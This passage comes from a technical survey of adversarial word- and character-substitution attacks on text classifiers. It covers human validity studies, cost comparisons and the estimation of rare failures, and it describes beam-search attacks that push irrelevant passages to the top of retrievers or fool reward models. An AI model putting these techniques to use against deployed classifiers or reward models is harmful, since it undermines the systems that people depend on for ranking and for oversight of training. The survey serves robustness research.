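Yang and colleagues ran two human studies for the journal version. The first used the reviews from the earlier test in which each attack changed words until the prediction flipped. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled each text as positive, negative or neutral. A text counted as misleading if the majority chose neutral or the wrong label, or if there was no majority.

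| Reviews | Human accuracy, % | Fall from originals, points | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.0 | – | 0 |
| Greedy Attack | 84.4 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| DeepWordBug | 81.6 | 7.4 | 25.8 |
| Saliency-FGSM | 80.7 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| Delete-1 Score | 77.1 | 11.9 | 18.2 |

Every altered review had fooled the classifier, yet people still labelled most of them correctly. The paper attributes Greedy Attack's good result to its small number of changes. This can't be the full explanation, because DeepWordBug changed the most words and misled fewer people than Saliency-FGSM or Delete-1 Score. Delete-1 Score masks the words that matter most to the classifier, which may leave readers unable to tell whether a review is positive or negative. If they then answered "neutral", this would lower the method's score, because "neutral" counted as wrong.

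Greedy Attack lowered human accuracy the most per changed word, by about 2.2 points, compared with 0.3 for DeepWordBug. The paper doesn't give the number of reviews in this study. If there were 200, as in the second study, the fall of 4.6 points would be about nine reviews, which could be due to chance.

The second study tested Gumbel Attack on 200 successful examples from each of two datasets. Human accuracy fell from 83.3% to 75.8% when the attack changed two words in each film review, but only from 93.3% to 91.2% when it changed ten characters in each news item. Readers can often recover a misspelled word from its context, so attacks that change characters can produce valid examples even when the changes are obvious.

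Accuracy on the original film reviews was lower than in the first study (83.3% compared with 89.0%), perhaps because reviews that are easy to attack are also harder for people to label. The review with the missing DVD menu is a likely example.

The 2018 preprint, where both attacks chose from the 500 most frequent words, reports a different human study. Three workers judged each of 200 film reviews on which both attacks had succeeded. Human accuracy fell by 10.5 points for Greedy Attack and 7.5 for Gumbel Attack. Yang and colleagues compare this with the drop in the classifier's accuracy over all reviews, which was 75% for Greedy Attack and 25% for Gumbel Attack. But the workers saw only successful attacks, where the classifier's prediction had always changed, so the gap between people and the classifier on the same texts is much larger than this comparison suggests.

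Greedy Attack's fall was 10.5 points in the preprint but only 4.6 points in the journal version. Restricting candidates by embedding distance in the journal version may have made the examples more valid, but the two studies also differ in how they chose the reviews, how many workers labelled each one and when the attack stopped. To isolate the restriction's effect, the same workers would have to label attacks on the same reviews with both candidate sets.

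All these studies asked workers only for labels. A worker could find the sentence with "amazing impressed" absurd and still label it negative, which counts in the attack's favour.

### What happens when the limits are tighter

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presents TextFooler, the ranked synonym search mentioned earlier, and claims that it preserves meaning, grammar and the labels that people give. Morris and colleagues tested the first two claims. They asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and an earlier genetic attack 2.70, both below the 4 that Morris and colleagues considered acceptable. Half of TextFooler's outputs had more grammatical errors than the original text, according to LanguageTool, an automatic grammar checker.

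They then tightened TextFooler's limits. They raised the minimum similarity from 0.5 to 0.9 for swapped words and to 0.98 for the original and changed texts, and rejected changes that introduced errors according to LanguageTool. The table gives success rates against BERT in per cent. The last two columns give the rates when they removed one of the similarity limits and kept the other limits.

| Data | TextFooler | All limits tightened | No word limit | No sentence limit |
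|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0 | 13.9 | 87.1 | 45.0 |
| Yelp | 93.2 | 5.3 | 74.6 | 22.9 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6 | 10.6 | 52.9 | 28.7 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 94.5 | 7.2 | 69.8 | 31.2 |
| MNLI sentence pairs | 95.1 | 14.8 | 82.7 | 44.4 |

Attack success fell by 71 to 88 points, but the average rating for preserved meaning on the three review datasets rose to between 3.94 and 4.18. People's accuracy at telling real short film reviews from altered ones fell from 69.2% to 58.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

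Some of the surviving examples are convincing. For instance, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" changed BERT's prediction from negative to positive.

A weak search does not seem to explain the low success rates. With the same tight limits on the short film reviews, a genetic search succeeded on 12.0% of inputs, only slightly more than TextFooler's 10.6%. But the limits probably reject many good examples, because a strict word threshold favours other forms of the same word over real synonyms. The true share of texts with a valid and natural adversarial example could therefore be higher than the rates in the table.

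The tightened attack introduced no grammatical errors according to LanguageTool, but Chiang and Lee show that LanguageTool misses many wrong verb forms. They took 1,039 news items in which it found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per item into the wrong form. LanguageTool then found an average of only 0.97 errors. They also noticed that the tightened attack often produced this kind of wrong verb form, so it in effect exploited a weakness in the grammar checker as well as in the classifier.

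### Whether synonym attacks use synonyms

Chiang and Lee also examined 26,600 word swaps by PWWS, which takes its candidates from WordNet. Only 20.2% were synonyms in the right sense. Another 75.4% were synonyms of some other sense, and about 3.8% were other forms of the original word. PWWS pools the synonyms of all of a word's senses, so its candidates can include synonyms of the wrong sense.

The 20.2% may be too low, because an automatic tool decided which sense each original word had, and a good synonym could count as a mismatch if the tool chose the wrong sense. WordNet is also a strict standard. Replacing "striker" with "player" in a football report would usually be harmless, although the words are not synonyms. Even so, 20.2% is much lower than the name "synonym attack" suggests.

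In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) examined four word-substitution attack methods. They combined human ratings of individual substitutions with a probabilistic analysis and concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks did not preserve meaning. Adding a post-processing step reduced the success rates of leading attacks to below 5%.

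Figures this high are easier to understand if every substitution in a text has to be acceptable. TextFooler changes about nine words in a typical news item. If each change independently had a 70% chance of preserving the meaning, all nine would preserve it in only 4% of texts. The label could stay correct far more often, because a news item can still be about sport after several odd substitutions.

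The claim that BERT is robust should also be limited to attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms. These attacks may rarely produce good examples, but typing errors can do so more easily, as the small fall in human accuracy on the news items suggests.

### Validity and naturalness in the same study

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the largest of these human studies, with 378 participants, nine attacks and over 3,000 texts. The attacks targeted sentiment classifiers, and no text was longer than 50 words. Participants gave the correct label to 88.8% of the original texts and 71.9% of the altered ones. They suspected that a computer had altered 21.4% of the originals and 60.3% of the altered texts.

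The table shows seven of the nine attacks.

| Attack | Source of candidates | Correctly labelled, % | Suspected of alteration, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | BERT | 55.4 | 50.6 |
| CLARE | masked language model | 55.4 | 55.9 |
| Particle swarm | HowNet | 63.5 | 68.5 |
| BERT-Attack | BERT | 71.1 | 63.9 |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8 | 65.5 |
| Fast genetic attack | counter-fitted embeddings | 84.2 | 46.5 |
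| TextFooler | counter-fitted embeddings | 85.9 | 61.5 |

The labels were positive and negative, so guessing would give about 50%. BAE and CLARE did little better, probably because a language model can fill a gap with a fluent word that reverses the opinion. An attack can do well on naturalness and badly on validity, or the other way round. People suspected BAE's texts less often than TextFooler's, but TextFooler's were much more likely to keep their label.

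Counter-fitted candidates did best on validity, as expected from their separation of antonyms, although the attacks also differ in other ways. The particle swarm's texts had low validity, so the much higher success rates of HowNet candidates in the earlier search benchmark probably came partly from changing the correct label.

The number of changed words had no linear correlation with validity, but texts with more changes aroused more suspicion. A small budget k therefore seems to make examples more natural but not more valid. This makes sense because changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a short review.

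Participants most often suspected an altered text when its meaning was unclear. They suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they rated "not clear" and only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear". They suspected fewer of the altered texts in which they saw grammatical errors (44.6%) than of those in which they saw none (73.0%), perhaps because people expect real online reviews to contain mistakes.

Human accuracy fell by 17 points here, compared with 4.6 points for Greedy Attack. The two results are compatible because these texts were much shorter and the attacks changed up to 40% of the words.

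### Where the attacker enforces quality

An attacker can restrict the candidate set, add a penalty to the objective or build a quality factor into the target distribution.

Restricting the candidate set excludes some words no matter how well they would fool the classifier. But attackers often build the set for each word without looking at the rest of the sentence. In an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed "surprisingly romantic ride" in a film review to "surprisingly sappy motorbike". "Motorbike" is related to "ride", but not in the sense the reviewer meant. A candidate set also can't ensure that a new word agrees with its neighbours, as in Greedy Attack's "a unconvincing cast".

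A penalty can cover the whole text, as GBDA's fluency and similarity terms do, but a large enough gain against the classifier can outweigh it. If the similarity score averages over words, one bad replacement lowers the score very little in a long text. Suppose an unchanged word scores 1 and "unconvincing" scores 0.6 as a replacement for "fantastic". The average is 0.96 in a ten-word sentence but 0.9987 in a 300-word review.

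Waghela, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Text Generation with Dynamic Contextual Perturbation*, also use a similarity penalty. Their printed objective is

L_model + λ · L_sim

where L_model is the classifier's loss and L_sim is the squared distance between the embeddings of the original and changed texts. The attacker wants a high loss and a small distance, so the formula needs a minus sign before λ if the attacker is to maximise it. They report an average similarity of 0.94 on news items, compared with 0.63 for BERT-Attack. This is weak evidence that the meaning survived, because the attack is designed to keep the texts' embeddings close, and antonyms can pass such a test.

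A quality factor in the target distribution also lets an attack trade quality against success, at a rate set by the exponents. The factor doesn't penalize flaws it doesn't measure. MHA's language-model factor measures fluency but not meaning, so MHA accepted the change from "near his mouth" to "near his car". A similarity factor would help only if it could detect the change in meaning.

The attacker can also exclude texts that fail a check completely by setting the factor to zero. Roth and colleagues did this with their reward for paraphrases, but many of the final examples still lost their original label, so a strict rule does not help much if the check misses changes in meaning.

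### Language models as judges

Human studies are slow and expensive, so a researcher might use a language model to judge validity and naturalness. Morris and colleagues suggest training a model to recognise altered texts, and mention GROVER, a language model that could identify its own generated news articles with high accuracy. But recognising entire articles from a known generator is very different from detecting one changed word in a review.

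A judge's agreement with people has to be compared with a baseline. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, a judge that repeated the original label for every altered text would have agreed with 72% of the participants' answers, so agreement of about 72% would be no evidence that a judge can recognise an invalid example.

A judge may also share the victim classifier's weaknesses. If it too labelled the "amazing impressed" review positive, its output would wrongly indicate that the correct label had changed, and a valid example would be rejected. If an attacker uses the judge as a filter, the surviving examples will include ones it wrongly accepted, as happened with LanguageTool. Researchers therefore need to compare the judge's decisions with people's on texts that passed its filter, as well as on a random sample.

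### What an invalid example can still show

One reply to these criticisms is that bad examples still show a classifier's reliance on single words. This is convincing for examples that are unnatural but valid. A classifier that calls a film review positive because of "amazing impressed", despite "lackluster and dull" a few lines later, gives too much weight to one word. Gumbel Attack exploits the same fault with stock words such as "cup".

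The reply is weaker when the correct label changes. A classifier should change its prediction when "good" becomes "bad", so such an example can show which words the classifier uses, but not that it uses them wrongly. To show that, a researcher has to find changes that affect the classifier's prediction much more than people's judgment.

How much validity and naturalness matter also depends on the attacker's purpose. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that hate speech fails if readers no longer find it hateful, and a phishing email may fail if its wording makes them suspicious. By contrast, Morris and colleagues describe someone distributing an illegal PDF to readers who know it has been altered and don't mind, as long as it keeps its meaning.

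Invalid examples can harm adversarial training because they teach the classifier the wrong labels. When Morris and colleagues added 7,382 TextFooler examples to a training set of 9,595 short film reviews, accuracy on ordinary reviews fell slightly. Adding 825 examples from the tightened attack instead raised accuracy slightly. Neither set made the classifier significantly more robust to the two attacks.

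## Comparing attack families on equal terms

The results for Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack suggest searching when there are few inputs and training a generator when there are very many, because search succeeds more often but a trained generator needs less computation per input. Yang and colleagues rate their own methods similarly, giving Greedy Attack "Highest" for success and "Low" for efficiency, and Gumbel Attack "Medium" for success and "High" for efficiency.

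The rule holds only if both attacks could make the same changes, the resources they use can be measured in the same unit, their successes are equally valid, and better training can't raise a generator's success rate. Some of these assumptions have better evidence than others.

### The same words to choose from

In the journal version's word-level experiments, the two attacks chose replacements from different sets of words. Greedy Attack could use only words whose embeddings lay within 0.5 of the original word's, while Gumbel Attack could use any of the 500 most frequent words. Each restriction allows some replacements that the other excludes. The frequency list lets an attacker write "worst" anywhere in a review, while the distance limit allows rarer words such as "unconvincing" if they are close enough to the original word.

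One review shows how much the candidate replacements matter. In the 2018 version, Greedy Attack replaced "emotions" with "worst" in a review of a Cinemascope epic, giving the lead actor "a limited range of worst". In the journal version, it changed "bit" to "really" and "entertaining" to "amusing" in the same review. Both attacks switched the classifier's label to negative, but the second stayed much closer to the original text.

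The 2018 comparison is fairer because Yang and colleagues gave every method the same 500 candidate words. Greedy Attack still had three times the effect of Gumbel Attack on the film-review classifier, so different candidates don't explain the gap, at least on that classifier.

### Costs in different units

Greedy Attack uses queries, an optimised table uses gradient steps and a generator uses training. Clock time measures all three in the same unit, but it also depends on the hardware. Yang and colleagues base their efficiency ratings on a threshold of one second per input on a single GPU, so a faster GPU could move an unchanged method from "Low" to "High". The rule as printed is reversed and labels the slower methods efficient.

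By the same ratings, Gumbel Attack has no advantage over Saliency, which masks the positions with the largest gradients. Both get "Medium" for success and "High" for efficiency, and Saliency needs no training. Unlike Gumbel Attack, however, Saliency needs the victim's gradients for every new input.

Access also affects what a query costs. A commercial service may charge for each query and limit how many can be made, while an attacker with a copy of the model pays only for computing time. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack designed for commercial services. The attacker, who sees only labels, queries the victim on 50 of the texts to be attacked, sorts these into a few broad groups by text and label, and trains a substitute classifier to predict the groups. The attacker then uses the substitute to work out the changes and sends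 each altered text to the victim once.

With a single query per text, the attack's highest success rate was 50.81%. It would use about 1,050 queries for 1,000 texts, compared with 1.4 million for Greedy Attack at 1,400 queries per text. But the count of 1,050 leaves out the computation on the substitute model.

Which attack is cheaper can depend on the attacker's prices and access. Suppose, using invented prices, that a paid query costs $0.001, an hour of computing costs $2, and an attacker has 10,000 texts. Greedy Attack would need 14 million queries, which would cost $14,000. If the substitute attack takes 50 hours of computing, it costs about $110, of which $100 is for computing and the rest is for queries. If the attacker instead has a copy of the victim that handles a thousand queries a second, the 14 million queries take just under four hours and cost about $8, while the substitute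 attack still costs $100. A single cost figure is therefore meaningful only when the attacker's prices and access are stated.

### Counting only valid successes

An attacker who needs valid examples should divide the cost by the share of attempts that produce one:

cost per valid example = C / (s × v)

C is the cost per attempt, including a share of any training cost; s is the success rate; and v is the share of successful examples that are valid. Both attacks in this table are invented.

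| | Queries per input | Success rate | Valid share of successes | Queries per success | Queries per valid example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 600 | 80% | 25% | 750 | 3,000 |
| Attack B | 1,000 | 50% | 80% | 2,000 | 2,500 |

Attack A uses fewer queries and succeeds more often, but Attack B produces valid examples more cheaply.

The valid share must come from successful examples only. A change that reverses a text's meaning is more likely to change the model's prediction, so successes tend to be valid less often than failures. If all of A's failed attempts kept their correct label, 40% of all its outputs would be valid. Using 40% in the formula would give 1,875 queries per valid example and wrongly put A ahead.

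People also have to judge enough texts to estimate the valid share precisely. If they judged 20 of A's successes and found 5 valid, the 95% confidence interval for the valid share would run from about 11% to 47%. A could then need anywhere from 1,600 to 6,700 queries per valid example, so the study couldn't show which attack needed fewer.

Counting only valid examples can't change which attack needs fewer queries per success if the gap between them is large enough. In the film-review experiment by Roth and colleagues, the high-budget search used about 18 times as many queries per success as the trained rewriter, not counting training. Their small human evaluation found similar shares of valid examples for the two attacks, with the rewriter's slightly higher, so the rewriter stays ahead after adjusting for validity.

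### Whether a generator has to do worse

In principle, a large enough generator network could match any search that always gives the same result for the same input, because such a search defines a fixed mapping from inputs to changed inputs that the network could learn. A network of practical size may only approximate that mapping on inputs it hasn't seen.

The experiments by Yang and colleagues can't settle this, because they used one small network design for Gumbel Attack on all three datasets, with only 50 or 100 filters in most layers. A shortage of training data probably doesn't fully explain the attack's results. The Yahoo! Answers training set had 1.4 million questions, 56 times as many as the 25,000 film reviews, yet Gumbel Attack still succeeded less often there than Saliency-FGSM, which needs no training. The Yahoo! Answers classifier also had ten topic classes and a different design,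 so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data.

Gumbel Attack also submits one untested guess per review, so a fairer comparison would give it the same 1,400 queries as Greedy Attack. Its generator assigns a probability to every position and word, so the attacker could test the 1,400 most probable combinations and submit the best.

Later results suggest that testing several attempts per input closes much of the gap. With 48 attempts, Roth and colleagues' rewriter nearly matched or beat a high-budget search, though it was also free to rephrase whole sentences, which may have helped.

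### What repeated draws add

If each independent draw succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n draws succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1, 22 draws give 90%, provided the attacker can check the results.

But the formula applies to one input at a time. Suppose p is 0.2 for half the inputs and 0 for the other half. The average is still 0.1, but 22 draws succeed on 99% of the first half and none of the second, or about 50% overall. Putting the average into the formula overstates the result whenever inputs differ in difficulty, because further draws add little on easy inputs and nothing on impossible ones.

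The error can be large, as it is for Roth and colleagues' rewriter. About 41% of its paraphrases of film reviews worked. If every paraphrase of every review had that same chance of working, independently of the others, 48 attempts on a review would almost never all fail, but they did on 14.5% of the reviews. Some reviews must have been much harder than others, or paraphrases of the same review must have tended to fail together.

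The same ambiguity affects PCAA, the table-based attack of Xu and colleagues. With two changes, it succeeded on 80.5% of intrusion records, counting a record as a success if any of 100 draws worked. The result would be the same if each draw had a 1.6% chance of success on every record, or if success were certain on 80.5% of the records and impossible on the rest. Another 100 draws would raise the success rate to 96% in the first case and add nothing in the second. This calculation ignores the fact that Xu and colleagues also tried several penalty limits.

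Xu and colleagues plotted the optimised probabilities for a few randomly chosen positions at three budgets. In each plot, one value was far more probable than the others. This suggests the second case, in which most of the 100 draws are nearly identical. The success rate of a single draw would show whether this holds for all the records, and it would also be a fairer comparison with a search that submits one result.

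Draws from a Markov chain aren't independent, so the formula doesn't apply to them. If a chain accepts one proposal in ten, 22 steps produce about two moves, and so about three different texts. Even if each text had an independent 10% chance of success, the overall chance would be 27%, not the 90% that the formula gives for 22 draws. The formula can also underestimate the chance of success, because a chain that moves towards better texts is more likely to succeed later in the run. It does apply to separate chains started independently on the same input, so 22 chains with a 10% chance each have a 90% chance of at least one success.

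### Finding a failure and measuring how common failures are

A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists, which would take full enumeration or a proven bound. It also can't estimate how probable a failure is under a stated distribution of changes, such as typing errors, because its queries aren't random draws from that distribution. If n independent random draws produce no failure, the probability of failure is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, or about 0.3% after 1,000 draws. But for the 400-word review with two changes and 500 candidates, 0.3% of the 20 billion possible texts is 60 million, so an attacker may still have millions of successful changes to find.

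If only one of the 20 billion texts fools the classifier, an adversarial example exists, but a uniform random draw has a one in 20 billion chance of finding it. That probability is what matters to someone worried about accidental errors, but someone worried about a determined attacker should care that the example exists at all.

Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, make a similar distinction for language models. Adversarial training finds an input on which the model behaves badly and trains on it. They propose estimating the total probability of such inputs instead. Their formal version takes a language model M that returns one token, a distribution D over inputs and a target token t, and asks for

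P(M(x) = t), with x drawn from D

The failure probability depends on both the model and the distribution D. For the same model, it can be tiny on ordinary text and large on text full of typing errors.

### Importance sampling

The direct way to estimate a failure probability q is to draw inputs from D and count the failures. When q is small, getting the standard error down to 10% of q takes about 100/q draws. That is 10 million draws if q is one in 100,000, and 100 billion if q is one in a billion, which would take over three years at a thousand draws a second. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) tests methods on probabilities across this range and treats direct sampling as infeasible there.

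*Importance sampling* draws from a different distribution, g, that makes failures common, and then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the probability of x under D, the estimate from n draws is

q ≈ (1/n) × Σ p(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)

where the sum includes only the draws that fail.

Suppose a model fails only when two particular words appear at two particular positions, and each appears independently with probability 1/1,000. The failure probability is one in a million, so the direct method needs about 100 million draws to estimate it with a relative standard error of 10%. If g raises each word's probability to 1/2, a quarter of the draws fail, and each failure has a weight of (0.001/0.5)² = 0.000004. The expected estimate is 0.25 × 0.000004 = 0.000001, which is the correct probability, and 300 draws are enough for the same relative standard error.

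The estimate is right on average as long as g gives some probability to every input that can fail, but a single run can still be badly wrong. Suppose the same model also fails for an unrelated reason with probability 1 in 100,000, and g doesn't make this second kind of failure more common. The true total is then about 11 in a million. The chance of seeing the second kind of failure in 300 draws is only 0.3%, so the estimate will almost always be close to one in a million, which is 11 times too low. In the rare runs that include such a failure, the estimate is far too high. The error usually can't be detected from the draws themselves.

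### From attack to estimate

The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* presents two methods for choosing g, which closely resemble the attacks described earlier. The first uses gradients to find a product distribution, in which token positions are independent, like the tables in GBDA and PCAA. The second uses Metropolis-Hastings to draw from a distribution in which tokens depend on one another. Since Metropolis-Hastings never computes the constant Z, the weights p(x)/g(x) are known only up to a constant factor, which the researcher also has to estimate.

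However, a good attack can make a poor estimate. The best table for an attacker puts all its probability on one adversarial example, but that table is useless for an estimate because it misses every other failing input. For example, if both "Los Angeles" and "San Diego" change a label, an attacker needs only one of them, but the estimate must include both. The ideal g for an estimate covers all the failing inputs, each in proportion to its probability under D.

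Another approach, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each input. It splits the activations for each draw into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder. It then combines each such part with every remainder, so 10,000 draws give 100 million combinations. This way it can estimate the probability of a failure that didn't occur in any of the draws.

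Recombining the parts is valid only if they are independent. The method first transforms the activations so that the parts are uncorrelated, but, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* points out, this doesn't generally make them independent. For example, two numbers that take the values (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) equally often are uncorrelated, but they are never both 1. Recombining them produces (1, 1) one time in sixteen, so if a failure requires both to be 1, the method would estimate its probability at about 6% even though it never happens.

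The forum post *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* reports that importance sampling performed best in Wu and Hilton's experiments, which covered only single-token outputs. The post's own method can handle any behaviour that can be checked as pass or fail. It measures the failure rate on interpolated versions of a model that fail often, then extrapolates to the version of interest. For example, if the rate falls from 10% to 1% over one interpolation step, the method predicts 0.1% after the next. The post notes that this pattern is an empirical finding and may not hold in other settings.

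Some researchers fix the input and study the randomness of the model's output. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling to estimate how often a given query leads to a harmful answer. Such rates matter at scale because a model that answers a billion queries a day, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of a harmful answer, will give at least one harmful answer on about 63% of days. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, 2026) uses Markov chain methods from statistical physics to sample rare completions, and reports a 10⁸-fold improvement over direct sampling. This factor depends heavily on the event, because direct sampling becomes less efficient as the event gets rarer.

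### One search, three kinds of change

Sharing a search procedure also makes comparisons between attacks fairer. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked three kinds of text-scoring model in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. Retrievers find passages for a search query, rerankers put those passages in order, and reward models grade a language model's answers during its training. An attack succeeded if an irrelevant passage ranked first, or if an answer that people had rejected scored higher than the one they preferred.

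Every attack used a beam search that kept 16 texts and scored 256 candidates at each step, for up to 512 steps. The attacks differed only in the source of their changes. Simple edits inserted, deleted or swapped characters and words, gradient swaps used the HotFlip score, and the third attack took its words from a masked language model. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the average number of steps in brackets, counting a failed attack as 512 steps.

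| Model attacked | Simple edits | Gradient swaps | Masked-model swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 99.7 (63) | 100 (16) | 100 (34) |
| Reranker | 94.2 (122) | 97.9 (62) | 93.8 (88) |
| Reward model | 93.3 (98) | 95.3 (94) | 99.3 (49) |

Almost every attack succeeds at this budget, so the number of steps is more informative than the success rate. Gradient swaps needed the fewest steps against the retriever and the reranker. Against the reward model, masked-model swaps needed about half as many steps as gradient swaps, even though they don't use the victim's gradients. So the best attack against one kind of model may not be the best against another, even with the same search.

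The steps take different amounts of compute, because gradient swaps need backward passes through the victim model and masked-model swaps need runs of a second model. Testing one reward model with gradient swaps on 300 answers took about 24 hours on a single H100 GPU, or nearly five minutes per answer.

Tamber and colleagues also show how much the search budget can affect a conclusion. They compared an ordinary retriever with one trained to resist simple edits, using two search budgets.

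| Search | Most candidates scored | Ordinary retriever | Trained to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 texts, 8 variants each, 128 steps | 8,192 | 72.2% | 9.3% |
| 16 texts, 16 variants each, 512 steps | 131,072 | 99.7% | 78.0% |

Training appears to lower the success rate by 63 points with the smaller search, but by only 22 points with 16 times as many candidates. Comparing attack families at one budget can mislead in the same way, since one method may do well early while another keeps improving. Success rates at several budgets would show whether this happens.

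These attacks allow far more changes than the two-word attacks on film reviews, and the success criterion doesn't check validity. In one example, the query is whether caffeine is a narcotic, and the irrelevant passage is about trees. After 113 masked-model swaps, the passage ranks first, and its last sentence mentions rats that "rapidly begin craving coffee". The passage still doesn't answer the question, so the ranking is wrong. More swaps like these could make a passage relevant, and a high rank would then be correct.

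All three attacks are forms of search, so the study doesn't compare search with the other families. Xu and colleagues come closer, because they tested greedy search and PCAA on the same classifiers with the same budgets. Across three datasets and five budgets, PCAA's success rate ranged from level with greedy search to about 10 percentage points higher. Part of that lead may come from PCAA's larger number of final checks.

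### The four families side by side

The figures in this table come from different classifiers, datasets and rules, so the success rates show what each family has achieved but can't be used to rank the families.

| | Search | Optimised distribution | Trained generator | Markov chain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Usually output probabilities | Gradients of the victim or of a substitute | Gradients or outputs during training, few or no queries later | Usually output probabilities, labels alone for LBA |
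| Cost per input | About 60 to 62,000 queries | About 1,000 forward and backward runs, then up to 100 draws | One run of the generator, or 48 queries with checking | About 50 to 1,400 queries |
| Set-up cost | None | None with direct access | About 100,000 to 5.6 million passes | None, given a ready language model |
| Success | 5% to 99% | 46% to 97% | 25% to 93% with one attempt, up to 96% with 48 | 54% to 99.9% |
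| Variety | Usually one result, several if the search keeps a population | Many draws, but from one table with independent rows | Can collapse onto stock words | Wide in theory, but short runs stay near the start |
| Control of quality | Candidate set and checks | Penalties in the objective | Reward, discriminator or checks | Factors in the target distribution |

The variety row has the weakest support, because none of the experiments described here measured the variety of all four families on the same inputs. The entry for generators rests partly on 15 printed examples from one small network. The entries for optimised distributions and Markov chains follow mostly from how the methods work, and nobody ran the chains in these experiments long enough to test what they would eventually cover.

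The low end of the success range for generators comes from a single 2018 network design, so it is weak evidence of what a larger generator could do. The range for search is wide mainly because the candidates and limits vary. The 5% figure, for example, is TextFooler's success rate on Yelp reviews under the tightened rules of Morris and colleagues.

The set-up figures for generators are partly estimated from the size of the training data, and they count only passes through the victim. They leave out failed training runs and the work of choosing a design. Search also involves hidden set-up work, because someone has to build the synonym lists, embeddings and grammar checks it relies on.

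The quality row describes how an attacker can control quality, not how well that control works. In the human studies, the candidate words seemed to affect quality more than the attack method did. BAE and TextFooler both use search, yet TextFooler's texts were far more likely to keep their label. A generator or sampler that took its words from BAE's candidates could easily produce texts that lose their label too.
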